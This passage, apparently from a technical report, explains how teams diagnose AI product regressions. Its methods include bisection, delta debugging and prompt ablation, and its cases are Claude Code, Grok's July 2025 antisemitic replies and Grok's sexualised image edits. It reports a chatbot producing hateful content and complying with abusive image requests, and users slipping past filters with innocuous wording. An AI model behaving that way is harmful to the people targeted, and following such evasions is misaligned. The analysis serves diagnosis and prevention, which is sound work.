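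After an early swap, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. Some of this was noise. In control runs, where the same model continued, the smaller model departed from its own recording in over 90% of runs and the larger one in about half. Comparing the swapped run only with the original recording would therefore exaggerate the effect of the new weights, so the team also needs control runs.

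Gonuguntla also checked whether separate recorded runs of the models could predict the result of switching between the models. In five cases, either the prediction or the real run was a success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. There were few such cases because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks by themselves, and the tasks tested programming ability, not safety. The problem with the method should still apply to safety tests, so after changing an agent's weights, a team has to let the agent continue live in a copy of the environment.

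### When the model and the prompt combine

Putting back the old weights in the example about medicines shows whether they matter in the new product. To see how the weights and the prompt work together, the team needs all four combinations. Suppose these are the shares of replies that leave out the warning:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| New model | 1.4% | 4.0% |

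Starting from the old product, the new model alone adds 0.4 percentage points and the new prompt alone adds 0.2. If the effects simply added up, the new product would fail 1.6% of the time. It fails 4.0% of the time, and the remaining 2.4 points are the interaction:

4.0 − 1.4 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.4.

One possible explanation is that the old model puts warnings at the start of its replies and the new model puts them at the end. The new prompt includes an instruction to keep answers short, and the new model shortens its replies by dropping the end, including the warnings. Neither the new order nor the instruction removes many warnings on its own.

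Neither the model nor the prompt alone explains this regression. Restoring the old model lowers the failure rate from 4.0% to 1.2%, a fall of 2.8 points, while restoring the old prompt lowers it to 1.4%, a fall of 2.6 points. Together the two repairs seem to account for 5.4 points of a 3.0-point regression because each removes the same interaction between the new model and the new prompt. If the model team and the prompt team each tested only their own repair, both could measure its effect correctly and report that they had found almost the entire cause.

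If a company needs to divide the increase between the two changes, it can average each change's effect over the two possible orders. The new model adds 0.4 points if it comes first and 2.8 if it comes after the new prompt, an average of 1.6. The new prompt adds 0.2 points if it comes first and 2.6 if it comes second, an average of 1.4. The two averages add up to the total increase of 3.0 points. Economists call this division the Shapley value. It splits the interaction equally by convention, so the model's larger share is a poor reason to blame the model team. The four original rates are more useful for choosing a repair.

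Detecting small effects and interactions takes large samples. With 1,000 independent replies in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.9 points, so an estimated interaction of 2.4 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the new model's separate effect is about 0.5 points, which is larger than the effect itself. The team would need roughly 12,000 replies per cell for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the same significance level. Pairing the replies by request can reduce the standard errors and the number of replies needed.

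Sometimes either change alone is enough to cause the regression. If each change raised the failure rate to 4.0% by itself, and both together left it there, restoring one old part would not lower the rate. A team that restored each part in turn might wrongly conclude that neither change was a cause. Testing each change separately on the old version of the product would reveal the mistake, because each would raise the failure rate.

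Every additional part doubles the number of combinations. Six parts make 64, which is usually too many to test with thousands of replies each. The team can instead add each change separately to the old product and remove each one separately from the new product, which takes 12 tests plus the two complete versions. If the effects of adding the changes sum to much less than the regression, or the effects of removing them sum to much more, the team knows that some of the changes interact.

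### Bisection

A company may have made dozens of changes between the last good version and the first bad one. If it made them one after another, the team can find the cause by bisection, starting with a test of the version halfway along. If that version is good, the change that caused the regression came later, and otherwise it came at or before that point. Each test rules out about half the remaining changes, so *n* changes take about log₂ *n* tests, or 6 tests for 64 changes.

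The search can be faster if the team has reason to suspect one part of the list. *BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a method that divides the list by probability instead of by number of changes. In its example, a fault in the GCC compiler could have come from any of 172,573 changes. Ordinary bisection took 18 tests to find the faulty change, and the new method took 10 because it searched recent changes first. The example favors the method because the faulty change was only 181 changes from the end. For an AI product, the team could give more weight to changes that reached users just before the failures began.

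These counts assume that one test shows whether a version is good or bad. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 4%, a single reply reveals almost nothing. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, worked out how many observations such a search needs. For small gaps, and leaving out smaller terms, the number is about

2*τ*(1 − *τ*)/*ε*² × ln *n*,

where *τ* is the midpoint between the two failure rates and *ε* is half the gap between them. Here *τ* is 0.03 and *ε* is 0.01, so searching 64 changes takes about 2,400 replies, and more if the team wants to be very sure of the answer. If the gap were half as wide around the same midpoint, the search would take about four times as many.

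Making a failure more frequent often takes less work than collecting more replies. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes an attack on the container software crun that worked only when two events happened in the right order. The attack succeeded in 13 of 2,000 attempts. At that rate, a search through 67 changes would need at least 1,584 runs on average to be 95% accurate. An amplified version succeeded about a quarter of the time, which reduced that minimum to 37. For a chatbot, the team could search with the 50 prompts that fail most often, then check the suspected change on ordinary requests in case the failures on those prompts have a different cause.

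Google has studied this problem on a large scale because many of its software tests pass or fail partly by chance. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses Bayes' rule after every test to update the probability that each change caused the failure, and the probability that none did. About 40% of the 13,600 test failures in the study were not caused by any change, and in such cases ordinary bisection can easily identify a culprit where there is none. The method was more accurate than every version of bisection tested. When a change had caused the failure, the method found it about 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for simple bisection, so most of the benefit came from recognising false alarms.

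A team searching for a safety regression needs to alter this method slightly, because a chatbot that fails 4% of the time will pass a single test 96% of the time. Henderson and colleagues assume that a broken version always fails, so they treat a version that passes once as good. Suppose the failure rate is 1% before the harmful change and 4% after it, and 3 of 100 replies from the halfway version fail. This result is about 3.2 times as likely at 4% as at 1%. If the odds were even before the test, they are now about 3.2 to 1 that the harmful change is in the first half of the list. The team can use the updated probabilities to choose the next version to test, without labeling the halfway version good or bad.

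Bisection can also stop without an answer. *Flake bisect* describes an automatic tool for bisecting intermittent failures in V8, Google's JavaScript engine. The tool stops if it can't reproduce the failure reliably at the start, if the search takes too long, or if the older builds are no longer available.

Interactions between changes cause a less obvious failure, because bisection always identifies a single change. If changes 3 and 6 are harmful only together, version 6 is the first bad one, and the search identifies change 6 alone as the cause. Undoing change 6 removes the symptom, which seems to confirm the result, but change 3 remains in the product.

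A masked bug is misleading in a similar way. In the 2025 case at Anthropic where engineers removed an old workaround, a bisection would have stopped at the removal, even though the bug was older. If a later change hides a bug again before another exposes it, the versions alternate between good and bad, and the search may stop at either point where the product got worse. The team can check for this by testing a few versions spread across the whole list before starting the bisection.

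### Delta debugging

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) introduced delta debugging, a search that can find changes that cause a failure only in combination. It tests different subsets of the changes, so their order doesn't matter.

The method divides the changes into two halves and applies each half separately to the old version. If one half causes the failure, the search continues there. If neither does, the failure needs something from both halves, so the method searches each half while keeping all of the other half in place. Zeller gives an example with eight changes, where only 3 and 6 together cause the failure:

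| Test | Changes applied | Result | Conclusion |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Passes | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Passes | The failure needs both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Passes | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fails | Continue with 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fails | Change 3 is necessary |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | Fails | Continue with 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Passes | Change 6 is necessary |

Bisection would have taken three tests and reported only change 6. When a single change causes the regression, the number of tests in delta debugging also grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. In the worst case, where every change is needed to cause the regression, delta debugging takes just under two tests per change.

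Zeller developed the method after an update to the debugger GDB made it incompatible with his graphical interface. The update had changed 178,000 lines, which he grouped into 8,721 edits. Many combinations of edits didn't produce a working program, so testing them gave no result. When this happens, the method divides the edits into smaller groups and tries again. The first search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Keeping related edits together reduced this to 289 tests and 20 hours.

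A change of wording caused the failure. GDB used to introduce one of its replies with "Arguments to give program being debugged", and the new version began it with "Argument list". The new wording was better English, but the interface could no longer parse the reply. A prompt edit can cause a similar failure in an AI product, for example by changing how the model phrases its refusals, so that a filter that looks for the old phrase stops working.

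Delta debugging suits the lines of a system prompt, settings, tool descriptions and program code, because a team can combine these freely. Removing one prompt line at a time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, is easier but can miss two lines that each cause the failure by themselves. Searching training changes takes much more computation, because nobody can remove one reward signal from finished weights, so each new selection of changes would need another training run.

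The original method also requires each test to give a clear pass or fail. For a chatbot, each test is a comparison over hundreds or thousands of replies, with a threshold the team sets beforehand. With a threshold of 2.5% in the example about medicines, the new model and the new prompt would pass separately and fail together, as the method requires. But if each of seven tests had an independent 5% chance of a wrong result, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one error, and an early error misdirects the rest of the search. The team should therefore finish by retesting the suspected changes on new requests, both alone and together.

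If two separate faults each cause the failure, delta debugging finds one of them. Zeller recommends undoing that one and running the search again. Investigators would have had to do this to find the three separate faults in Claude Code.

### Tests that point to a layer

Before starting a long search, a team can often rule out much of the system by quickly checking where the failure appears.

| Where does the failure appear? | What this supports | Main confounder |
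|---|---|---|
| Through the bare API, without the product's prompt, memory or tools | A cause in the weights or the serving layer | The API may use another model version or other default settings |
| On one platform only | A cause in that platform's serving system or app | Platforms have different users and may get updates on different days |
| Only in long sessions | A cause in memory or in how the harness handles earlier messages | Long sessions involve harder tasks and more chances to fail |
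| Only with one setting | A cause in the setting or the code behind it | People who choose that setting may ask for different things |
| In the new product with the old weights | A product-side cause | A prompt written for the new model may not suit the old one |

Replay removes several of these confounders, because the team can send the same requests to both platforms or through both settings. When comparing long sessions with short ones, the team should measure failures per reply, because longer sessions have more chances to fail. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, 18% of sessions with 200 replies will contain a failure, compared with 0.5% of sessions with five replies.

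The first test helped narrow the search in the Claude Code case, which concerned quality and not safety. Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that its API and the software running the model were unaffected, which left the product layer. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026), users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they used. Such differences are a reason to also test by setting and by session.

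One of the bugs also shows how specific a test may have to be. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An engineer checking the complaints in a new session would have seen nothing wrong, however long the session ran, unless they left it for more than an hour and then came back.

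The new weights can contribute to a regression even if the new model behaves safely through the bare API. In the example about medicines, the new model fails only 1.4% of the time with the old prompt, and it might do just as well with no prompt, but the new weights are still necessary for most of the regression. Similarly, if the failure disappears when the team puts the old weights into the new product, the new weights are necessary for the failure but may not be sufficient. The team can test whether they are sufficient by also putting the new weights into the old product.

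### Building on another company's model

Companies that build products on a provider's model can change their own prompts, tools and filters, but the provider controls the weights and the serving layer. Their best protection is to pin the version by requesting a dated model, such as GPT-4o-2024-05-13, instead of a general name that the provider can point to new weights.

A pinned model's behavior can still change. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse in August 2025 because of faults in Anthropic's serving systems, with no change to the API. A company can watch for such changes by sending the same set of assembled inputs to its pinned model every day. These inputs bypass the company's own product, so a lasting change in the results points to the provider.

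The company also needs rules for accepting a new version. Chishti and colleagues proposed a procedure in their April 2026 study on governing updates. The company writes "production contracts", which are measurable requirements for its product. It then groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and records the model version and the time. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group falls below its threshold. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of the database code has to pass its tests, all structured output has to follow the required format, and none of the code may contain a security violation. If the new version fails, the company can rewrite its prompts, change its workflow or fall back on another model, and then test again.

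Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models and found some evidence for separate thresholds. Code for databases and logins stayed mostly stable, while tasks that required JSON, a structured data format, changed more. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information. These are mainly format failures, but they could affect safety if the output went to a filter that could no longer read it.

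The study was a small trial of the procedure. The researchers entered their 25 prompts by hand, and each model produced at most 125 replies. Even if all 125 had been independent and free of security violations, the true violation rate could have been as high as 2.4%. The website didn't show exact version numbers or let the researchers control the model's settings. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition and acknowledge that they had no systematic way to choose prompts. The trial shows that a team can carry out the procedure and find some differences, but it doesn't show how many harmful updates the procedure would stop.

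The provider may retire the pinned version and force its customers to switch models. Companies often rewrite their prompts for the new model at the same time, which changes two parts at once. While both models are still available, they should test the old and new prompts on each, as in the two-by-two example. They should also save a large set of the old model's full replies, including replies to requests that have never caused trouble. Once the old model is gone, they can still score those replies with a new grader, but they can't send the model new requests. If a user then reports a kind of harm that the saved requests don't cover, they can't find out whether the old model would have done the same.

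## Causes in prompts, settings, memory and features

The same weights can give a safe or an unsafe reply to the same question, because a model's output depends on everything in its input. If *θ* stands for the weights, *m* for the user's message and *c* for everything the product adds to it, the model gives each possible reply *y* the probability

*P*(*y* | *m*, *c*, *θ*).

A shortened conversation or a web page from a search changes *c* just as a new system prompt does, and leaves *θ* alone.

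### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's report on Claude Code is the fullest public account of causes in the product layer, though it covers the quality of programming work in March and April 2026, not safety. The three changes Anthropic identified also affected two related products.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
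| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper, faster return to a session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Less text | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

According to these dates, none of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16, except for people still running an older version of the program. If the three changes explain the whole decline, complaints about new work should have fallen in those six days. Anthropic published no daily figures, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

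The first change was a deliberate decision to make medium effort the default. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and it used up people's allowances. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained why it made the change in a message inside the product.

Users could switch back with a command, but most never did, even after Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible selector. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Most people keep the default, so a team that runs its safety tests only at the highest effort isn't testing what most customers use.

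### How Claude lost its reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for an edit are available to the model on later turns. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of each recent conversation, which makes the next message cheaper and faster to handle. The cache expires when a session sits idle.

When a user returns after an hour, the servers therefore have to process the whole conversation again, which counts against the user's allowance. Anthropic's Boris Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, where one new message could use up a significant part of that allowance, according to InfoQ. Anthropic chose to delete the old reasoning when the user returned because the servers had to reprocess everything anyway.

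The bug repeated the deletion on every later request, so the servers kept only the latest block of reasoning. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. The deletions also stopped the cache from working. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast, a complaint that had seemed unrelated to the lost reasoning.

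The same kind of fault could easily be dangerous in other work. Suppose an agent works out early in a task that a folder holds another customer's files and that it must leave them alone. If the agent recorded this only in its reasoning and the harness deletes that reasoning, the agent may open the folder an hour later. A harness that summarises long conversations creates a similar risk when the summary omits a restriction. A team can test for this by placing a restriction early in a session and measuring how often the agent breaks it 50 turns later, with the trimming switched on and off.

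Anthropic's bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests (tests of small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. It occurred only after an idle hour, and two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the versions customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

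Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes to see whether it could have caught them. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the people running the test already knew the bug was there. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the faulty change. A better test would include many harmless changes to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms, because engineers soon ignore a tool that flags everything.

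### Prompt ablation

The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and used a broader set of evaluations than before. This is prompt ablation. If *p*(all) is the failure rate with the full prompt and *p*(all − *i*) is the rate without line *i*, the line's effect is

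*a*ᵢ = *p*(all) − *p*(all − *i*).

If removing a line from the prompt lowers the failure rate, the line makes failures more common. For example, a medical chatbot might leave out a needed warning in 4.0% of replies. If the rate falls to 1.5% without the line "keep replies under 100 words", that line accounts for 2.5 percentage points. If it falls only to 3.9% without "be warm", the team can probably leave that line alone. Replacing the suspect line with a neutral sentence is also useful, because removing text changes the length of the prompt and the position of every later line, and either could affect the replies.

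One of Anthropic's evaluations showed a 3% drop with the length limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't say whether this means 3% or 3 percentage points, how many test cases there were, or how many other evaluations showed no drop. A single bad result among many could be chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. The company removed the limit immediately, which was sensible even on modest evidence because the only downside was somewhat longer answers.

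Anthropic also wrote that the line caused damage "in combination with other prompt changes", so tests that added it to an older prompt might have found little wrong. Ablating a line from the full new prompt measures its effect alongside the rest of that prompt, but can only reveal harms that the evaluations measure. The weeks of testing before release missed the problem because the tests were too narrow.

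Thorough ablation takes a lot of computation. Removing the lines of a 40-line prompt one at a time, and testing each version on three models with 20 evaluations of 500 cases each, requires 40 × 3 × 20 × 500 = 1.2 million replies. A team can reduce the number by first removing lines in groups, or by testing only the lines that changed.

Users can run rough versions of the same experiment, but they tend to change too much at once. One Reddit user claimed that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic's announced fix. He wrote a script that countered five suspected faults before each edit, and reported better results. InfoQ treats these results as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limit, but the support is weak because any of the other four corrections could have produced them.

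### The complaints and the new controls

In early March, Anthropic began looking into reports of problems, and it published its findings on April 23. It says the early reports were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and that its staff and evaluations couldn't reproduce the problems at first.

Many users saw this as dismissal. Nolan writes that the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that later messages presented some changes as for users' benefit. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting anyone who raises concerns". Anthropic rejected the charge that it lacked openness and said it had fully documented the technical causes.

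Both sides could be describing events accurately. Engineers whose copies of the program work well have an honest reason to doubt a complaint, but the person complaining is still wrongly blamed. Staff and customers were using different builds, so it was a mistake to treat a failure to reproduce the problem as evidence against it.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to use less of it. All three changes did reduce computation in some way. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever deliberately degrading its models. The dates and code are better evidence than motive for identifying which change caused the decline.

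The closest thing to a safety claim was about insecure code. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, a figure that combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of programming tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those rates are worryingly high, but they hardly differ and come from a comparison of models, so they don't show that the changes to Claude Code made the code it writes less secure.

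Stella Laurenzo's audit on GitHub was more useful for diagnosis. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it. According to InfoQ, the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account doesn't confirm everything she claimed. Investigators can use records of how an agent works to detect a change even when nobody has graded the finished product.

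Anthropic's new controls correspond fairly closely to what went wrong:

- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt now has to go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, with continued line-by-line ablation.
- Changes meant for one model must apply only to that model. The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got it too.
- Changes that might make Claude less capable get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a stretch of observation before wider release.
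- More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- The code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code.

The display change hid the reasoning bug in the public version too, so using that version would not have been enough to expose it. A test that resumed a session after an hour idle, in several display modes, would have been more likely to reveal it.

### Grok in July 2025

Faulty instructions led to a safety regression in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly on the social network X when someone tags its account. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

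xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the chatbot added a set of deprecated instructions, old ones that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies.

xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

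If this is right, the results of the ablations would have depended on which threads were used for testing. An instruction to match the tone of a post does little harm in a reply to a question about football, and a team that tested it only on friendly threads would have concluded that it was safe. xAI published no failure rates with and without each line, and didn't say which other lines it had tested. Its account is specific and plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

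Grok's instructions had already caused problems that year. In February, an employee edited them to tell Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

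The July fault came through code that added instructions to the prompt, so a review of the main prompt file could easily have missed it. Prompt reviews need to cover all the text that reaches the model, including anything other programs insert.

### Was the cause independent of the model?

xAI also claimed that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage*. In one sense this may well be true. If no weights changed on the night of July 7, the new element was in the product layer, and removing it could end the regression.

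But instructions affect a reply only through the weights that process them. None of the three lines mentions Jewish people or Hitler, and someone who gave a chatbot all three could reasonably expect blunt, chatty replies. Grok's praise for Hitler suggests that its training had made it too likely to adopt the views in a thread, or had not done enough to prevent this kind of content. The May incident is different because the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and developers train models to follow such instructions.

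Ablation varies the prompt but keeps the model fixed, so it can't show how much the model contributed. To measure that, xAI would have to run the same threads through other models, with and without the three lines, much as in the test of two models and two prompts. If the lines made every model antisemitic, they would be most of the explanation. If they only made the other models ruder, Grok's weights would be an important part of it. xAI has published no such comparison.

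Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". This sounds like a trait of the model itself, though a prompt can also make a model compliant. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought training and instructions had probably both contributed. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, pointed out that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common.

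xAI did acknowledge a fault in a model days later, in a related case. Users noticed that Grok 4, the successor that Musk launched on July 9, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about its own. xAI changed the prompt but added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). This was a different fault in a newer model, so it proves nothing about July 8. It does show that xAI itself sometimes uses the prompt to suppress a behaviour that comes from the weights.

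In a second prompt change, xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend. Czopek, citing The Verge, writes that the new text told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The antisemitic posts followed this update. Neither instruction is among the three lines that xAI blamed, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes very similar wording as part of the faulty prompt.

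The timing gives some support to xAI's explanation. The public change had been in place since the weekend, but the posts in the screenshots Czopek describes date from July 8, after the deprecated lines had been added. If the public change had been enough on its own, similar posts should have appeared earlier. It could still have been necessary, since permission to be politically incorrect and an order to match the tone of a thread might do far more damage together than separately. Testing the deprecated lines without the public change would show whether it was necessary, but xAI's statement doesn't report such a test.

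The distinction also affects how safe the repaired product is. If the model readily adopts views expressed in its context, deleting three lines leaves it vulnerable to the next badly worded instruction, or to a similar one in a user's post.

### Memory and retrieved text

Instructions usually change when somebody edits them, but memory and search results can change every day without any release. A change log may therefore have no entry for the moment when a product got worse.

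When people asked Grok 4 for its surname soon after its launch, it answered "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about that name. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes xAI's explanation and its remedy, which was to adjust the prompts. Publicity about an incident with the previous model had become input to Grok 4. Replaying the question with search results saved from before July 8 would have shown whether the failure depended on pages published after that incident.

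Memory can also cause harm, as when ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. To find out whether memory contributed to a bad reply, a team can replay the request with the user's real memory, then with no memory, and then with an unrelated user's memory of about the same length, which can be invented to avoid the privacy problem. If the failure appears only with the real memory, something in that memory is responsible. If it also appears with the unrelated memory, the cause is more likely to be the way the product inserts memory, or the extra text itself.

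Memory can also outlast a rollback. Suppose a faulty update leads a chatbot to record that a man "has decided to stop his medicine and wants encouragement". Restoring the previous model and prompt doesn't delete that note, and the restored chatbot may go on encouraging him. The team has to find the notes the faulty version wrote and check or remove them. Finding them is difficult if the product doesn't record which version wrote each note.

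### Grok's image editing

A new feature can expose harmful behaviour that the model was already capable of. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The most authoritative account is *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's privacy law. X Corp., which runs X, and xAI both gave evidence and disagreed with the conclusions.

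The feature arrived in stages:

1. In March 2025, xAI let people ask the public @Grok account to generate images, and about a month later to edit them.
2. In July 2025, it introduced a model called Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's likeness in an edited picture.
3. On December 23 and 24, 2025, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X.

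xAI and X Corp. say they learned of the abuse on December 28. On January 8 xAI blocked @Grok from fulfilling such requests and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it extended the block to the other versions of Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, of which more than 23,000 appeared to show children. The Commissioner takes no position on the exact number.

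It isn't clear that Grok had become more willing to make these images in December. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites an anonymous worker on Grok's image generator, who told the Washington Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, the compliance rate could not have risen much, and the main change was in how many people made such requests.

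A comparison of failure rates on a fixed set of requests would miss this kind of deterioration. The number of harmful images a day is

harmful requests per day × share that Grok fulfils.

At a 90% compliance rate, 1,000 harmful requests a day produce 900 images, and 100,000 produce 90,000 (the request numbers are invented). Δ is zero because the rate is the same, yet the product does a hundred times as much harm. Before launching a feature, a team therefore needs to estimate both how many harmful requests it will attract and how the model will answer them.

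The button's role is uncertain. It sent people to Grok's website, where results are private unless shared, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok, which posts its pictures publicly and had been able to edit images for about eight months. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that the surge began when many users discovered they could tag Grok under a picture. Researchers at the detection company Copyleaks think it may have started with adult performers who asked for pictures of themselves as marketing, then spread to pictures of women who hadn't consented. The button may have contributed by making people aware of image editing, but imitation could have driven much of the growth. Daily counts of editing requests from the website and from @Grok would help to show which increased first, but the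 companies haven't published them.

xAI and X Corp. blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Some people evidently did this. But according to Gold, the research group AI Forensics found that plain terms such as "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were very common in 50,000 requests from the first week of the surge, and that 53% of the people in Grok's images wore minimal clothing. If ordinary requests succeeded so often, clever wording can't be the main explanation.

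Protection could also fail without the filters getting worse, because they weren't designed to catch what the new feature produced. One kind searched requests for particular words, such as "child", which a user needn't type when the child is in the photograph. Another compared pictures with databases of known abuse images, so it couldn't recognise a picture that Grok had just made. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan photographs for children and make the model more cautious when it finds one, but that this slows responses, takes more computation and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

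Training decisions may also have contributed. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI at first told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it, but that this policy had changed by summer 2025. Someone working on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-made nude images of people. Former employees also said that safeguards were loosened and that management ignored warnings. These accounts make it plausible that changes to the model contributed, but nobody has published a test comparing Grok's image models before and after the policy change.

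The clearest documented failure was in the privacy risk assessments done before the launch. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but didn't extend the assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general, but not @Grok separately, because it regarded the account as just another way to reach existing services. The Commissioner disagreed, because a picture posted in a public thread can do much more harm than the same picture in a private chat. In its assessment, xAI had also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, and hadn't considered that large numbers of people might make them.

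The Commissioner concluded that the companies had launched the feature without properly assessing its risks or building strong enough safeguards. This finding concerns responsibility under privacy law and doesn't establish how much the model, the filters and the public account each contributed. Other regulators may learn more. The European Commission is examining whether X submitted a risk assessment before deploying Grok's features, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October 2026, with no finding on whether X had broken its duties to protect people from illegal content.

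## Causes in the software and hardware that run the model

An AI product's behaviour can change even when its prompt, memory and weights stay the same. Engineers often revise the serving layer to make replies faster or cheaper. They might move the model to different chips, store its weights in fewer bits, or change which servers handle which requests.

### Rounding and batches

To work out the probability of each token, a chip adds up long lists of numbers and rounds along the way. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers, and 257 rounds down to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

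The fp16 format is more precise than bf16, with 11 significant bits, but it can't represent numbers above 65,504, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, in four open models, rounding error made the predicted probability of the same token fluctuate roughly 5 to 11 times as much in bf16 as in fp16.

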